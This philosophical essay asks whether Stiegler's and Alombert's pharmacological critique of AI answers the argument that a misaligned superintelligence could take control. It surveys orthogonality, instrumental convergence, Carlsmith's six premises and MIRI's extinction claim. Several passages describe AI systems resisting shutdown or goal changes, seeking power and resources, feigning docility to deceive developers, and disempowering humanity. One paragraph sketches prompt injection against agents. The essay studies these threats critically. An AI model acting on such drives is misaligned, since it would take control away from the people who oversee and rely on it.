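# Do French pharmacological critiques of AI answer the argument from misaligned superintelligence?

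## The argument that a misaligned superintelligence could take control

The pharmacological critique of artificial intelligence is a line of French philosophy that treats digital technology as a *pharmakon*, the Greek word for a drug that is both remedy and poison. Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020) began it, and Anne Alombert is among the philosophers who continue it. They judge a technology by its good and bad effects on minds and societies, and by the care it requires. They also dismiss superintelligence as a myth. Other people, many of them AI researchers, argue that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals could permanently take control from humanity. The question is whether the French critique refutes that argument or replaces it with a different question.

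Several ordinary words have narrow senses in this argument. A *superintelligence* is a system that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, whether or not it has a mind. A system is *misaligned* if it pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. *Takeover* means that AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against human wishes. This could happen without extinction, if people survive but can no longer decide anything important. Most of the reasons for thinking a takeover could happen come from two older claims about intelligence and goals.

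### Orthogonality: any goal, at any level of intelligence

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go together with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. The name comes from geometry. If you draw a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, nearly every point on it describes a possible agent. The thesis is the standard reply to the many people who expect that a machine clever enough to outthink us would also see that it ought not to harm us.

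In *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an alien who credibly offers us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, though nobody cares about paperclips as such. The planning skill is the same whatever we use it for. An artificial agent whose final goal was paperclips could use that skill without being paid, and better planning would get it more paperclips without giving it a reason to care about anything else.

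Bostrom's case depends on his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. An obvious objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is good and be moved to act on it. This objection fails if David Hume was right that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone, but Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume's view. An agent might grasp the moral truth and still have a standing desire strong enough to override it, or it might plan superbly and lack whatever faculty moral understanding requires. Bostrom borrows an example from the moral philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except for pains that will fall on a Tuesday, and who therefore prefers agony next Tuesday to a mild ache on any other day. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at getting what he prefers,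 which is the only sort of intelligence the thesis concerns.

The thesis is weaker than it sounds. Bostrom allows that a very simple system may have no room for complicated goals, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, "in principle" means only that a combination is logically possible, so high intelligence and decent goals might still go together in the systems that people actually build. The thesis removes the reassurance that a machine will be wise because it is clever, but it leaves open how likely a bad outcome is. Some philosophers also raise a separate and deeper objection, doubting that a machine can have goals at all in the sense required.

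### Instrumental convergence: the same means for different goals

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is a reason to think we could predict some of a superintelligence's behaviour even if it could have almost any final goal. Some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, raise the chance of achieving a very wide range of final goals in a very wide range of situations, so agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue them.

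The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had already made the core of this case in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), with the example of a chess-playing robot, and later condensed it in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). The robot's goal is to play good chess. It can't play if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. If more resources would improve its play, it has a reason to get them. Giving it a different goal would lead to less chess, so it has a reason to resist the change. Nobody programmed the robot to protect itself or gather resources; its reasons to do both follow from its goal of playing good chess.

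In the talk that went with the original paper, which Omohundro (2009) posted in transcript as *AGI-08 Talk*, he told his audience that such a robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The comparison has probably done his case more harm than good, because the reasoning uses no psychology. Bostrom objects even to the word "drive", since it suggests an inner tug that willpower may or may not resist. People file tax returns because not filing them would get in the way of nearly everything else they want to do, and nobody thinks of this as a tax-filing drive. That is the kind of reason he has in mind. His list of convergent aims has five entries:

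- continuing to exist;
- keeping one's present final goals;
- improving one's own cognition;
- developing better technology;
- acquiring resources.

Each entry has exceptions, and both men state several. A machine whose goal is to turn itself off has no reason to stay on. An agent might change its own goals to make a promise that others can trust. An agent that can't easily gather resources, or that is surrounded by rivals of equal power, may lose more than it gains by expanding. But the exceptions are narrower than they look. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there really are 32, and then to check that its first check was right. Each test is less useful than the last, but if the agent gives up nothing by using the resources and no other action serves its goal better, it has no reason to stop.

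Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, illustrates this with an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet both teams learned to seize and use the objects. The hiders even locked a ramp inside their own room before the seekers could reach it. Carlsmith cautions that this is limited evidence, because the world was very simple, it is unclear how much planning the agents did, and the designers seem to have built the game to see whether tool use would emerge. Other researchers have since put the general claim into mathematical form.

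Carlsmith also points out that instrumental convergence is an empirical claim about the systems people will build, so exceptions are logically possible. He imagines an AI that runs an electricity grid and schemes to send all the electricity to one town when it should serve two, yet never considers gaining control over people. Perhaps ordinary training would produce systems like that, since developers will punish any grab for power that they can see. He thinks this is possible but delicate, because the system would have to understand that power would help it and consistently ignore this.

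### Carlsmith's six premises

The two theses describe what some possible agents would have reason to do. For a takeover to happen, somebody must also build such an agent, get its goals wrong, put it to use and fail to stop it. Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote his report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out these steps as separate premises and gave each a probability. His argument concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems, which need not be superintelligent in the full sense. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as research, hacking, business strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to predict what they would gain from power over people.

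Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true. The last column is the running product.

| Premise (by 2070) | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
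| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, a drastic loss in the value of the futures open to us | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to about 5%. Takeover itself is premise 5, and the product of the first five premises is 5.4%. The last premise adds only that takeover would be very bad. The credences date from April 2021. In May 2022, around the time the report came out in its present form, he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the separate premises. The 5% figure is therefore a worked example that no longer matched his own estimate.

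Some of his reasons matter more than the numbers. On premise 3, he expects it to be hard to build an APS system that is safe in every possible situation, but he is much less sure that it will be hard to build one that is safe in the situations it actually meets. Selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training might help a lot. On premise 4, he expects warning shots, smaller failures that people notice and react to before the large ones. On premise 5, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is still very far from the end of human control. He adds that people have pulled back from dangerous technologies before, as with the retreat from nuclear power after its accidents and the general refusal to clone humans.

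The total is the product of the six figures, so halving any one of them halves the total. If a critic persuades us that safe systems will be fairly easy to build, and we cut premise 3 from 40% to 10%, the total falls from 5.1% to 1.3%. Cutting premise 1 by the same factor, on the ground that APS systems are mostly fantasy, also gives 1.3%. With the other figures unchanged, someone who is certain that people will build APS systems by 2070 gets 7.9%, and someone who raises premises 3 and 5 to 60% each gets 11.6%, which is close to Carlsmith's revised view.

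To bring the total close to zero, then, a critic has to lower the probability of at least one premise to near zero, or lower several by a good deal. Because the premises are conditional, a critic who argues that people would notice the danger and correct it has made a point about premises 4 and 5, and should not use the same point again to lower premise 3. Carlsmith also worries that people rarely give any single step a probability near 100%, so an argument tends to look less likely merely because it has more steps. As a check, he redid the estimate with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, since he says he had made the numbers consistent.

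The 5% is not a very reliable number. Carlsmith calls it unstable and subjective. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He regards the total as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, since such a catastrophe could happen without all six premises holding. But he also says the whole story feels like "a very specific way things could go", and that such pictures of the future usually turn out wrong. I think the list is useful mainly because a critic has to say which premise he or she disputes.

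### The stronger version of 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), are far more confident. MIRI has worked on the problem for two decades. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security). This claim is conditional and does not say when anyone will build such a system. A critic who thinks nobody ever will does not contradict it, though if that critic is right, the claim has no practical importance.

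MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay of the same year, argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level, since hardware is fast and easy to add to, and programs for games such as Go passed the level of top professionals soon after reaching it. It argues that superintelligent systems will be goal-directed, because finishing a long and difficult task in a world full of surprises requires steering towards the result despite obstacles. It also argues that their goals will be the wrong ones, because engineers do not write goals into a modern AI system. They train a network whose workings they cannot read, so such systems are "grown" more than designed. The essay compares this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and gave them a taste for sugar. That taste tracked good nutrition until people invented junk food. Training may likewise instil a stand-in for the intended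 goal, and the two may diverge once the system is powerful.

The last step is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal to humans. To a system that is moving a ball up a hill, a person in the way is an obstacle just as a wall is, and so is anyone who wants to switch the system off or change its goal. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares's central points are that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about us even slightly. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

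MIRI's estimate is much higher than Carlsmith's. The comparison is rough, because MIRI estimates the chance of extinction without a strong policy response and Carlsmith estimates the chance of disempowerment by 2070. But Carlsmith's six premises would have to average about 98% each to multiply to 90%. The two disagree most about whether people will be able to correct mistakes. Carlsmith expects people to see early failures, learn from them and quite possibly contain later ones. MIRI thinks that many of the relevant problems will not show up in weaker systems. Developers must then succeed on the first attempt that matters, because they cannot learn from a failure that kills them. Someone who accepts the rest of MIRI's essay but thinks that weaker systems will give fair warning would end up with an estimate much closer to Carlsmith's.

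The essay also relies heavily on the claim that most possible goals would be very bad for us. That is plausible for goals drawn at random, but developers train systems on human writing and select for behaviour that people approve of. The two sides dispute how far this shapes the underlying goals. MIRI answers that a system can pass an ethics test, or behave in a docile way when docility is to its advantage, without having the values it displays. This shows that good behaviour is weak evidence of good goals, but it does not justify the 98% figure. Omohundro, who did as much as anyone to start this line of thought, wrote in 2016 that he had seen no evidence that giving machines goals aligned with human values was extremely hard.

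### No consciousness and no malice

None of these versions requires a machine to be conscious, feel anything or hate anyone. Bostrom opens his paper with a warning against anthropomorphism, the habit of reading human motives into things that lack them, and he allows that a powerful system could be so alien that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs or desires. Carlsmith states in a note that the AI need not hate people. Harming them might be useful to it if they compete with it for resources or threaten its plans.

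Yudkowsky and Soares address this point on another page of their supplement, *Are you saying machines will become conscious?* They define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. A machine could do this without being conscious, much as a submarine crosses the sea without swimming as a person does. Their best guess is that today's systems are probably not conscious and that a superintelligence need not be, but they say the book's argument doesn't depend on this guess. In their scenario, people die as a side effect of what the machines build, whether or not the machines feel anything.

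All three versions do require goal-directed behaviour, meaning that the system picks its actions according to where they lead and keeps doing so when something blocks the way. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which nobody supposes longs for victory, but which plays to win, changes its plan when an opponent upsets it and cannot be persuaded to go easy. A critic may still argue that this notion of a goal is too minimal to carry over from chess to the world, or that AI systems will not have even this much, and either would be a real objection. But the defenders already grant that machines do not think, feel or want as we do, so pointing this out does not answer their argument.

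### What a critic can do with the argument

Epistemologists, following John Pollock, distinguish two ways of defeating a reason. Suppose a thermometer indicates that a child has a fever. If a better thermometer gives a normal reading, that rebuts the claim, because it is evidence that the child has no fever. If we learn that the first thermometer had been lying on a radiator, that undercuts the claim, because its reading is no longer evidence either way, though the child may still have a fever.

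Rebutting the argument for takeover requires showing that one of its premises is false, or at least very unlikely. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, attempts this in the case of Omohundro's robot. It objects that a chess program searches only through chess positions, which include no off switch, and that its goal has no meaning outside them. The objection works well against a chess program but less well against Carlsmith's systems, because he stipulates that they model the wider world, including what power in it would bring. The critic would then have to show that nobody will build such systems.

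To undercut the argument, a critic need not show that takeover will not happen, only that the reasons offered for it fail to support it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, treat the book by Yudkowsky and Soares as the nearest thing to a canonical case and criticise its evidence. They acknowledge a stake in the matter, since their critics say that their own work will destroy the world. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend the modest claim that a clever machine could have bad goals and then use it as though it showed that a clever machine probably will. This seems right as a criticism of careless uses of orthogonality, and Bostrom's own wording supports it. But an undercut premise still has whatever probability it would deserve without the faulty support, and for a question as open as Carlsmith's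 third premise that might not be low.

A critic can also explain why people believe the argument, which may flatter engineers, serve companies that want to seem powerful, or continue an old religious story about the end of the world. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* answers Yudkowsky and Soares largely this way, pointing to the ideology it finds behind them and to Yudkowsky's earlier failed predictions. Such explanations can be accurate and important without refuting any of the six premises, because people can hold a true belief for bad reasons.

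The pharmacological critiques do bear on one question, which is how much to trust expert opinion. Many readers take the risk seriously because eminent scientists do, and those scientists' belief counts for less if something other than the evidence explains it. Carlsmith applies this point to himself. He and the friends and colleagues he discusses AI risk with are heavily selected for being worried about it, and he expects this to bias his judgement in ways he cannot fully correct. This is a reason to rely less on anyone's headline probability, including his, but it gives no reason to think that safe systems are easy to build.

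Finally, a critic can say that what AI is doing now to attention, work, schools, or people's ability to think for themselves matters more. This disputes none of the argument's premises, and people who accept the argument can consistently agree. Carlsmith says at the outset that there are many other ways to be worried about AI, and his 5% estimate leaves out futures in which AI gives the wrong people too much power. The critic may be right about where most of our effort should go. But concluding that we should therefore stop worrying about takeover requires a further claim, either that takeover is very unlikely, which requires a rebuttal of the argument, or that the two concerns compete for the same money and attention, which is a claim about budgets and politics.

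Only rebutting and undercutting answer the argument, though the other two responses may well be worth making. Calling superintelligence a myth is ambiguous, because it can express any of the four. It can mean that no such system will ever exist, which denies the premise that anyone can build one. It can mean that the predictions rest on stories rather than evidence. It can also mean that the idea serves somebody's interests, or that it distracts us from harms already under way. A critic may intend several of these at once, but evidence for one is not evidence for the rest.

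## Stiegler's and Alombert's critique of AI as remedy and poison

Stiegler and Alombert begin by asking what a new tool does to the people who use it, rather than what a very capable machine might do. They take this question from Plato. In *A rational theory of miracles*, an interview with Ben Roberts and colleagues, Stiegler calls the question of memory in Plato the starting point of his work. Stiegler and Alombert's dismissal of superintelligence comes at the end of a long argument about writing, skill and machines, and looks merely impatient without it.

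### Plato's story about writing

In the *Phaedrus*, the Egyptian god Theuth presents his invention, writing, to King Thamus as a remedy for memory. In *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?* (*La Vie des idées*, February 2025), Alombert explains that this remedy was attractive because living memory is inexact and dies with its owner. A written record holds far more, more precisely, and can outlast the person who made it.

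Thamus expects the opposite. People who rely on written records will stop exercising their memories and recite things they have never understood. Alombert finds two further dangers in the same text. A culture renews itself when people remember what they have learned and interpret it in their own way, so a culture of mechanical repetition will become sterile. The sophists, who sold the art of arguing either side of a question, will also gain power over listeners dazzled by fine speeches.

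Plato calls writing a *pharmakon*, and both speakers in his story have a point. Writing did preserve knowledge, and most of us can no longer recite much from memory. Alombert concludes that there is no pure "augmentation", because a gain in one capacity brings a loss in another and a remedy can always turn into a poison. Her target is transhumanism, the movement that hopes to take human beings past their biological limits by technical means. She compares its promises of greater powers and endless life with Theuth's claims for writing.

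### From Derrida to Stiegler

Plato trusted live conversation to do what writing could not. Jacques Derrida denied that it could in his 1968 essay "Plato's Pharmacy". He argued that there never was a pure, living memory for writing to corrupt, because speech and thought already depend on marks and repetitions that come from outside the speaker. Nobody can therefore classify writing as simply good or simply bad, which Derrida expressed by calling it "undecidable".

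Stiegler was Derrida's student and accepted that the pharmakon is both remedy and poison. In *Elements of Pharmacology*, an interview republished after his death, he objects that Derrida has nothing positive to say about the pharmakon, when the decisive question is how to turn a poison into a remedy (Stiegler, Heidenreich and Weber-Stein, 2024). He had developed his own approach in the early 2000s as head of IRCAM, the music research institute at the Pompidou Centre in Paris. He studied the organs of the body together with the artificial organs we call tools and machines and the organisation of society. He says the same water technology can serve an industrial society well and destroy an economy in India.

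Almost anything can be a pharmakon in this sense, because the word describes a relationship. Stiegler's examples include tea, theology, a theory and a husband or wife. He also describes a 1979 concert in Paris at which the pianist Arturo Benedetti Michelangeli sat at the keyboard for some minutes without playing, announced that the piano was cold, and walked out. Stiegler thought that the piano had become part of Michelangeli, though the journalists called him a diva.

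Stiegler calls a good relationship of this kind adoption and a bad one adaptation. An experienced person can adopt morphine by taking the right dose for a short time to control pain, while an inexperienced person adapts to it and becomes addicted. The difference depends on knowledge, both an expert's and the practical kind that a cook or a parent has. In terms Stiegler borrows from physics, a toxic relationship increases entropy, roughly a drift towards disorder and sameness, while a good one builds up complexity.

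When interviewers pressed Stiegler on whether some drugs are worse than others, he answered that no pharmakon is bad in itself, not even the atomic bomb, because toxicity depends on the situation and has to be judged case by case. The theory therefore gives little guidance in advance about any particular technology. It counts both a bicycle and a nuclear arsenal as remedy and poison, but we want to know how much harm each could do and whether we could undo it.

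Adoption also takes time. Stiegler says alcohol took centuries to spread through the Americas, whereas an app may go out of date within months, so people have to adapt before they understand it. He grants that we can often understand a new tool's long-term effects only in hindsight. His pharmacological method relies on trial, error and repair, so it needs a society that can still make repairs. Yudkowsky and Soares think we would get no second attempt with a superintelligence. Pharmacology has no obvious way to handle such a case, although Stiegler's own complaint about speed is a reason to take it seriously.

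### Chatonsky's objection: who holds the medicine?

In *Les deux pharmakon*, the artist Grégory Chatonsky argues that Stiegler betrayed his teacher Derrida. For Derrida, a philosopher who writes about the pharmakon is using one, since his own text is writing too and may cure or poison its readers. Stiegler turned the pharmakon into an object that he could examine and dose from outside. The pharmacologist then resembles a pastor with his flock. He knows which effects are healthy and which are sick, and he doesn't suspect his own prescriptions. Chatonsky still considers the betrayal fertile, because it gave Derrida's idea some political use.

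He repeatedly says he is not sure that the charge is fair. Rereading Stiegler, he finds passages where Stiegler admits that every therapy is itself a pharmakon. He also asks what good it does to keep analysing the ambiguity of fire when the house is burning, and whether a man who sorts the good Derrida from the bad Stiegler is playing the pastor himself.

Stiegler's own words support the doubts. He told his interviewers that knowledge of this kind will always become a pharmakon in turn, and that Derrida's style had intoxicated some of its admirers. Mróz (2019), in *The Pharmacological Significance of Mechanical Intelligence and Artificial Stupidity*, quotes a passage in which Stiegler compares the struggle against stupidity to Sisyphus's labour, because the rock always rolls back down. Someone who believes this doesn't expect to remove the poison for good, though Chatonsky's harsher sentences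 suggest that Stiegler does.

A weaker form of the objection survives. Stiegler says that in the working-class families he worked with north of Paris, absolutely everyone is intoxicated with smartphones, even the babies. He diagnoses these families from above and doesn't report what they thought of the diagnosis. Calling other people's fear of superintelligence a myth raises a similar difficulty, because the critic claims to see from outside what they see only from inside. A consistent pharmacologist ought to ask what their own scepticism might keep them from seeing. Chatonsky doesn't apply his point this way, but the application follows from it. He isn't a hostile outsider, since EUR ArTeC (2025), the research school Alombert co-directs, lists him among the contributors to a volume she co-edited.

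### Proletarianisation

Stiegler turns Thamus's worry about memory into a theory of what industry does to knowledge, a process he calls proletarianisation. Alombert (2025), in *Pharmacologie de l'« intelligence artificielle »*, follows Stiegler and Marx in defining it as the process by which someone loses a piece of knowledge by transferring it to a machine, with no possibility of taking it back. In Marx's factory, the machine tool absorbs the craftsman's skill, and the worker who tends it no longer needs to have it. The definition doesn't require poverty, so it also covers a well-paid person who can no longer do his own work without a system he doesn't understand.

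The last condition, that the knowledge cannot be recovered, keeps the idea from covering every use of a tool. Someone who learns to read and write puts knowledge on paper and gets it back by reading. Alombert says that we must learn to count on our fingers and write out a multiplication before we can use a calculator well, and that we should likewise learn to construct an argument before we write instructions for a chatbot. Henri Verdier, the former French digital ambassador, adds in conversation with her that officers in the French navy begin their training on a sailing ship, which teaches them what the later machines do for them.

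Stiegler thought that the mechanised factory first took over practical skill, and that what people now call artificial intelligence takes over theoretical skill and even part of the ability to form a will and decide. Alombert extends this to speech. She argues that when a chatbot writes a letter for me, I give up the exercise of memory and imagination that would have made the letter mine. She traces the point back to Kant, who mocked the person who has a book to understand for him and a doctor to choose his diet, and who need not think so long as he can pay. In July 2025 the French government launched a plan to spread AI among businesses under the slogan "Osez l'IA !" (dare to use AI). Alombert contrasts this slogan with Kant's motto for the Enlightenment, "dare to know".

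She sees the same loss in friendship. A companion chatbot is always available, never disagrees for long and requires no patience, so its users may lose the social skills they develop by dealing with other people's awkwardness. She compares people who fall in love with their chatbots to Narcissus, who mistook his reflection for somebody else.

How much this is happening is an empirical question, and Alombert relies on one much-discussed preprint about ChatGPT users, which she admits may not be representative. But the mechanism is clear enough, and people can lose control through it even if no machine has goals of its own. A company can cause this by selling a convenient service to people who are glad to have it.

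### "All noetic intelligence is artificial"

Stiegler stated his position most boldly in a lecture in Shanghai in November 2018, where he started from the postulate that "all noetic intelligence is artificial" (Stiegler, 2018). *Noetic* comes from the Greek word for mind, and he uses it for intelligence that thinks, as distinct from the intelligence of a plant or a squirrel.

Stiegler first defines intelligence as the accomplishment of a goal, which orients behaviour but need not be consciously represented, so all living things have some intelligence. He then turns to human intelligence. Our ancestors began to make tools some three million years ago and painted caves some forty thousand years ago. Following the biologist Alfred Lotka, he calls this *exosomatisation*, the production of organs outside the body, such as arrows and libraries. Because these objects store experience, each generation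 can start from what the last one knew. Human thought developed within this store of experience and could not exist without it, so it has been artificial from the start.

Stiegler holds that people and their instruments form one intelligence. If he is right, comparing human and artificial intelligence as rivals misdescribes both, and we should ask whether a new instrument makes the whole better or worse. It can make it worse. An animal dies when its intelligence fails, but Stiegler thinks only an intelligence that depends on artefacts can be stupid. He adapts a warning from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who feared a "fascist ant-state". In Stiegler's version, people become like ants when they abandon their knowledge and leave digital traces that platforms use to steer them. He calls this artificial stupidity. He does not object to algorithms as such, and thinks engineers could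 redesign them to help people deliberate.

Stiegler's general definition of intelligence is close to Bostrom's. Both describe it in terms of reaching goals and leave out consciousness. In this lecture, Stiegler isn't troubled by machines that outperform us at particular tasks. He says that building machines capable of beating humans is "the very goal of exosomatization", since nobody would bother to make a bow or a car that was slower than a person. But he denies that algorithms have reason, which he distinguishes from the calculating understanding that they enlarge.

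Stiegler mentions Bostrom by way of a 2017 *Wired* article by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, which he quotes at length. In it, Kelly attacks what he calls the myth of a superhuman AI. He mainly objects that Bostrom and others picture intelligence as a single scale rising from small animals to geniuses. Kelly argues that there are many kinds of thinking, and that different animals and machines excel at different ones. A squirrel, for example, can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, and a pocket calculator is very good at arithmetic. Stiegler sides with Kelly but criticises him for overlooking the role of artefacts and social life.

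Kelly's point is a good objection to the inference that a machine cleverer in one respect will be cleverer in all. It is a weaker objection to the idea of superintelligence used in the takeover argument. A system could far exceed us at nearly all cognitive tasks even if the tasks had nothing in common and no single scale measured them, just as a large firm can outdo one person at accounting, chemistry and law. Stiegler doesn't address this, and his lecture doesn't discuss orthogonality or instrumental convergence.

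### Alombert on the robot myth

Alombert teaches philosophy at Université Paris 8 and co-wrote *Bifurquer* (2020) with Stiegler and others. She confronts talk of superintelligence most directly in her article in La Vie des idées. She begins with terms such as "smart phone", "machine learning" and "conversational agent", each of which attributes to a device a mental capacity that we used to reserve for persons. She thinks this habit suits the digital industries. It recurs in the books of Raymond Kurzweil, the engineer and transhumanist who popularised the "singularity", a moment when machine intelligence overtakes ours. She finds the same mythology in the open letter of March 2023, in which Elon Musk and various experts called for a pause in giant AI experiments and raised the risk that "digital minds" might threaten the future of humanity.

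Alombert draws on two earlier French philosophers to explain why this is mythology. Gilbert Simondon criticised what he called the mythical representation of the robot, in which we imagine the machine as a double of ourselves, with a soul and a separate, autonomous existence, although we design, make and use it. Georges Canguilhem, who supervised Simondon's thesis on technical objects, complained in a 1980 lecture on the brain and thought about phrases such as "conscious machine" and "artificial brain". He accepted that scientists could legitimately use them as models, but said that advertisers had turned them into propaganda that concealed "the presence of decision-makers behind the anonymity of the machine".

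These two criticisms are separable, and Canguilhem's seems more useful. A newspaper report that an algorithm refused somebody a loan leaves out the bank that chose the algorithm, and the prediction that "AI will replace teachers" leaves out the ministers who would have to replace them. Anybody who writes that AI might take over should remember that people will have built the system, paid for it and connected it to things that matter. But this doesn't make the prediction false. Carlsmith's premises, for instance, already include the people who build and deploy the systems.

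Simondon's point goes further, because the fear of takeover seems to depend on the robot's separate existence. Alombert concludes that we face a new industrial revolution, in which industry automates mental work as it once automated manual work, rather than the arrival of an algorithmic consciousness or a digital mind. She adds that neither philosopher denies the dangers of digital technology. In her view, their lesson is that the problem is badly posed (*mal posé*), and that we should ask what the automation of language will do to our minds and societies instead of whether machines will be able to learn or think.

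Alombert answers her own question with Plato's three dangers. People who delegate expression to chatbots may lose the ability to express themselves. Culture may become uniform, since she holds that language models, the systems behind chatbots, reproduce what is most probable in past texts and filter out what is original. And companies and propagandists can now produce persuasive falsehoods on a far larger scale than the sophists could. Once people know that any text may come from a machine, they may stop believing true ones too. These dangers are worth worrying about, and most of them don't depend on any view about superintelligence.

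Alombert offers a choice between "will machines think?" and "what will automation do to us?", and she prefers the second. This leaves out the question of what very capable systems would do if they pursued the wrong goals. Bostrom, Carlsmith and Yudkowsky all ask it, and they all say that the answer doesn't depend on consciousness. When Alombert denies that a digital mind is on its way, she therefore contradicts Kurzweil and the wording of the open letter as she reports it, but not these three writers. Her preferred question would cover their case if we took it broadly, because a permanent loss of control to machines would be a very poisonous effect of automation on society, and the idea of the pharmakon doesn't limit how strong the poison can be.

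Neither this article nor the longer one she published in July 2025 mentions Bostrom, orthogonality or instrumental convergence. In the later one, in a passage about the electricity and water that data centres consume, she calls for abandoning "the myth of general artificial intelligence" dear to Silicon Valley's transhumanists, but she does not argue there that such a system is impossible. Similarly, according to its publisher, *Penser l'intelligence artificielle*, edited by Alombert, Leveau-Vallier and Loreaux (2026), contains twenty or so contributions that focus less on AI's technical performance than on the democratic and cultural upheavals that come with automation. Alombert is free to write about other subjects, but without an argument that general AI is impossible, her use of the word "myth" rests on the criticism of anthropomorphism, which the main defenders of the misalignment argument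 accept, and on the suspicion that the idea serves an industry.

### Alignment, agents and machines that deceive

Alombert came closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers in *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine, 2026), where she discusses her book on "artificial stupidity" with Verdier and the entrepreneur and essayist Philippe Lemoine. The conversation appeared on 2 June 2026, too early to cover that summer's incidents with AI agents.

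Lemoine and Verdier bring up alignment when they praise Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and its efforts to give its models a constitution. Alombert agrees that it is important to align AI systems with values or moral objectives, but asks whether we can agree collectively on what these should be. A chatbot that perfectly matches its maker's idea of morality may still say "I" to teenagers who don't understand how it works, hold their attention, collect their data and show them advertising. She doesn't find this very moral, and she thinks we should first discuss whether to offer them such a service at all. She thinks talk about alignment risks missing the social and political questions, and she would rather align industrial development with ecological and democratic needs.

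Her example describes a system that does exactly what its makers want. In this debate, such a system counts as aligned, and the harm comes from its makers' aims. Misalignment is a different problem and needs a different remedy, because a democratic assembly could settle which values a system ought to have and its engineers might still be unable to instil them. Being able to instil any values would not have helped the teenagers, however, if the engineers' employer chose the values. Alombert's warning is a fair one for anybody who thinks technical success would be enough. It doesn't show that technical success is likely, and she doesn't claim that it does.

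She is blunter about general AI, whose development she considers a bad path that society cannot sustain economically, ecologically or socially. She adds that such systems carry many security risks, as do AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user with some independence. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a text that the agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent may obey them. She still expects agents to spread and to transform work, production and daily life.

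These objections are hard to reconcile with the word "myth", because they concern a project that people are pursuing. If general AI were only a fantasy, nobody would need to worry about its security. On a more charitable reading, Alombert's myth is the promise, the idea of a superior mind that will solve our problems or destroy us, while the data centres and the agents are real. This position is consistent, but it means that her reasons for refusing general AI are its cost, insecurity and owners, and that they would hold even if such a system were possible.

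Alombert reads Alan Turing's 1950 "imitation game" as a forecast of machines that can deceive, which he could make without claiming that they would think. Most people remember the game as a test of whether a computer can pass for a human, but she points out that the computer in the paper takes the place of a man who is trying to pass for a woman, so it imitates somebody who is himself deceiving. She thinks the forecast has largely come true. Drawing on Simondon, she warns that the same result doesn't prove the same process, since a calculator and a person can reach the same sum by quite different operations. She finds it as meaningless to ask whether an algorithm is intelligent as to ask whether a chair is sitting or standing.

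Alombert uses "deception" to mean that the design leads us to take a product for a person, and the company profits. Safety researchers more often mean that a system might mislead its developers about what it will do once they release it. But if a machine can deceive without thinking, as Alombert says, then the fact that it doesn't think does not protect us from the second kind of deception either.

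Verdier makes the conversation's only mention of catastrophe. He says that talk of an AI that might start a nuclear war always begins from the fact that the system has no grasp of reality. The others do not respond to this. His point fairly describes one kind of accident, in which a machine with a poor model of the world makes a terrible mistake, but the argument from misaligned superintelligence concerns machines with a good model of the world.

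### Small models, trials and contributive platforms

Alombert says that digital technology is not toxic by nature, and blames the few very large companies that control it and the business models they have chosen. She thinks better habits among users will not be enough, because a product's functions shape what people can do with it. Two systems that use similar techniques can have opposite effects. For example, she and her colleagues developed a tool that transcribes videos and lets a researcher search for the moment when someone says a particular word. This tool gives the researcher more to explore, whereas a chatbot that answers without showing its sources takes that exploration away.

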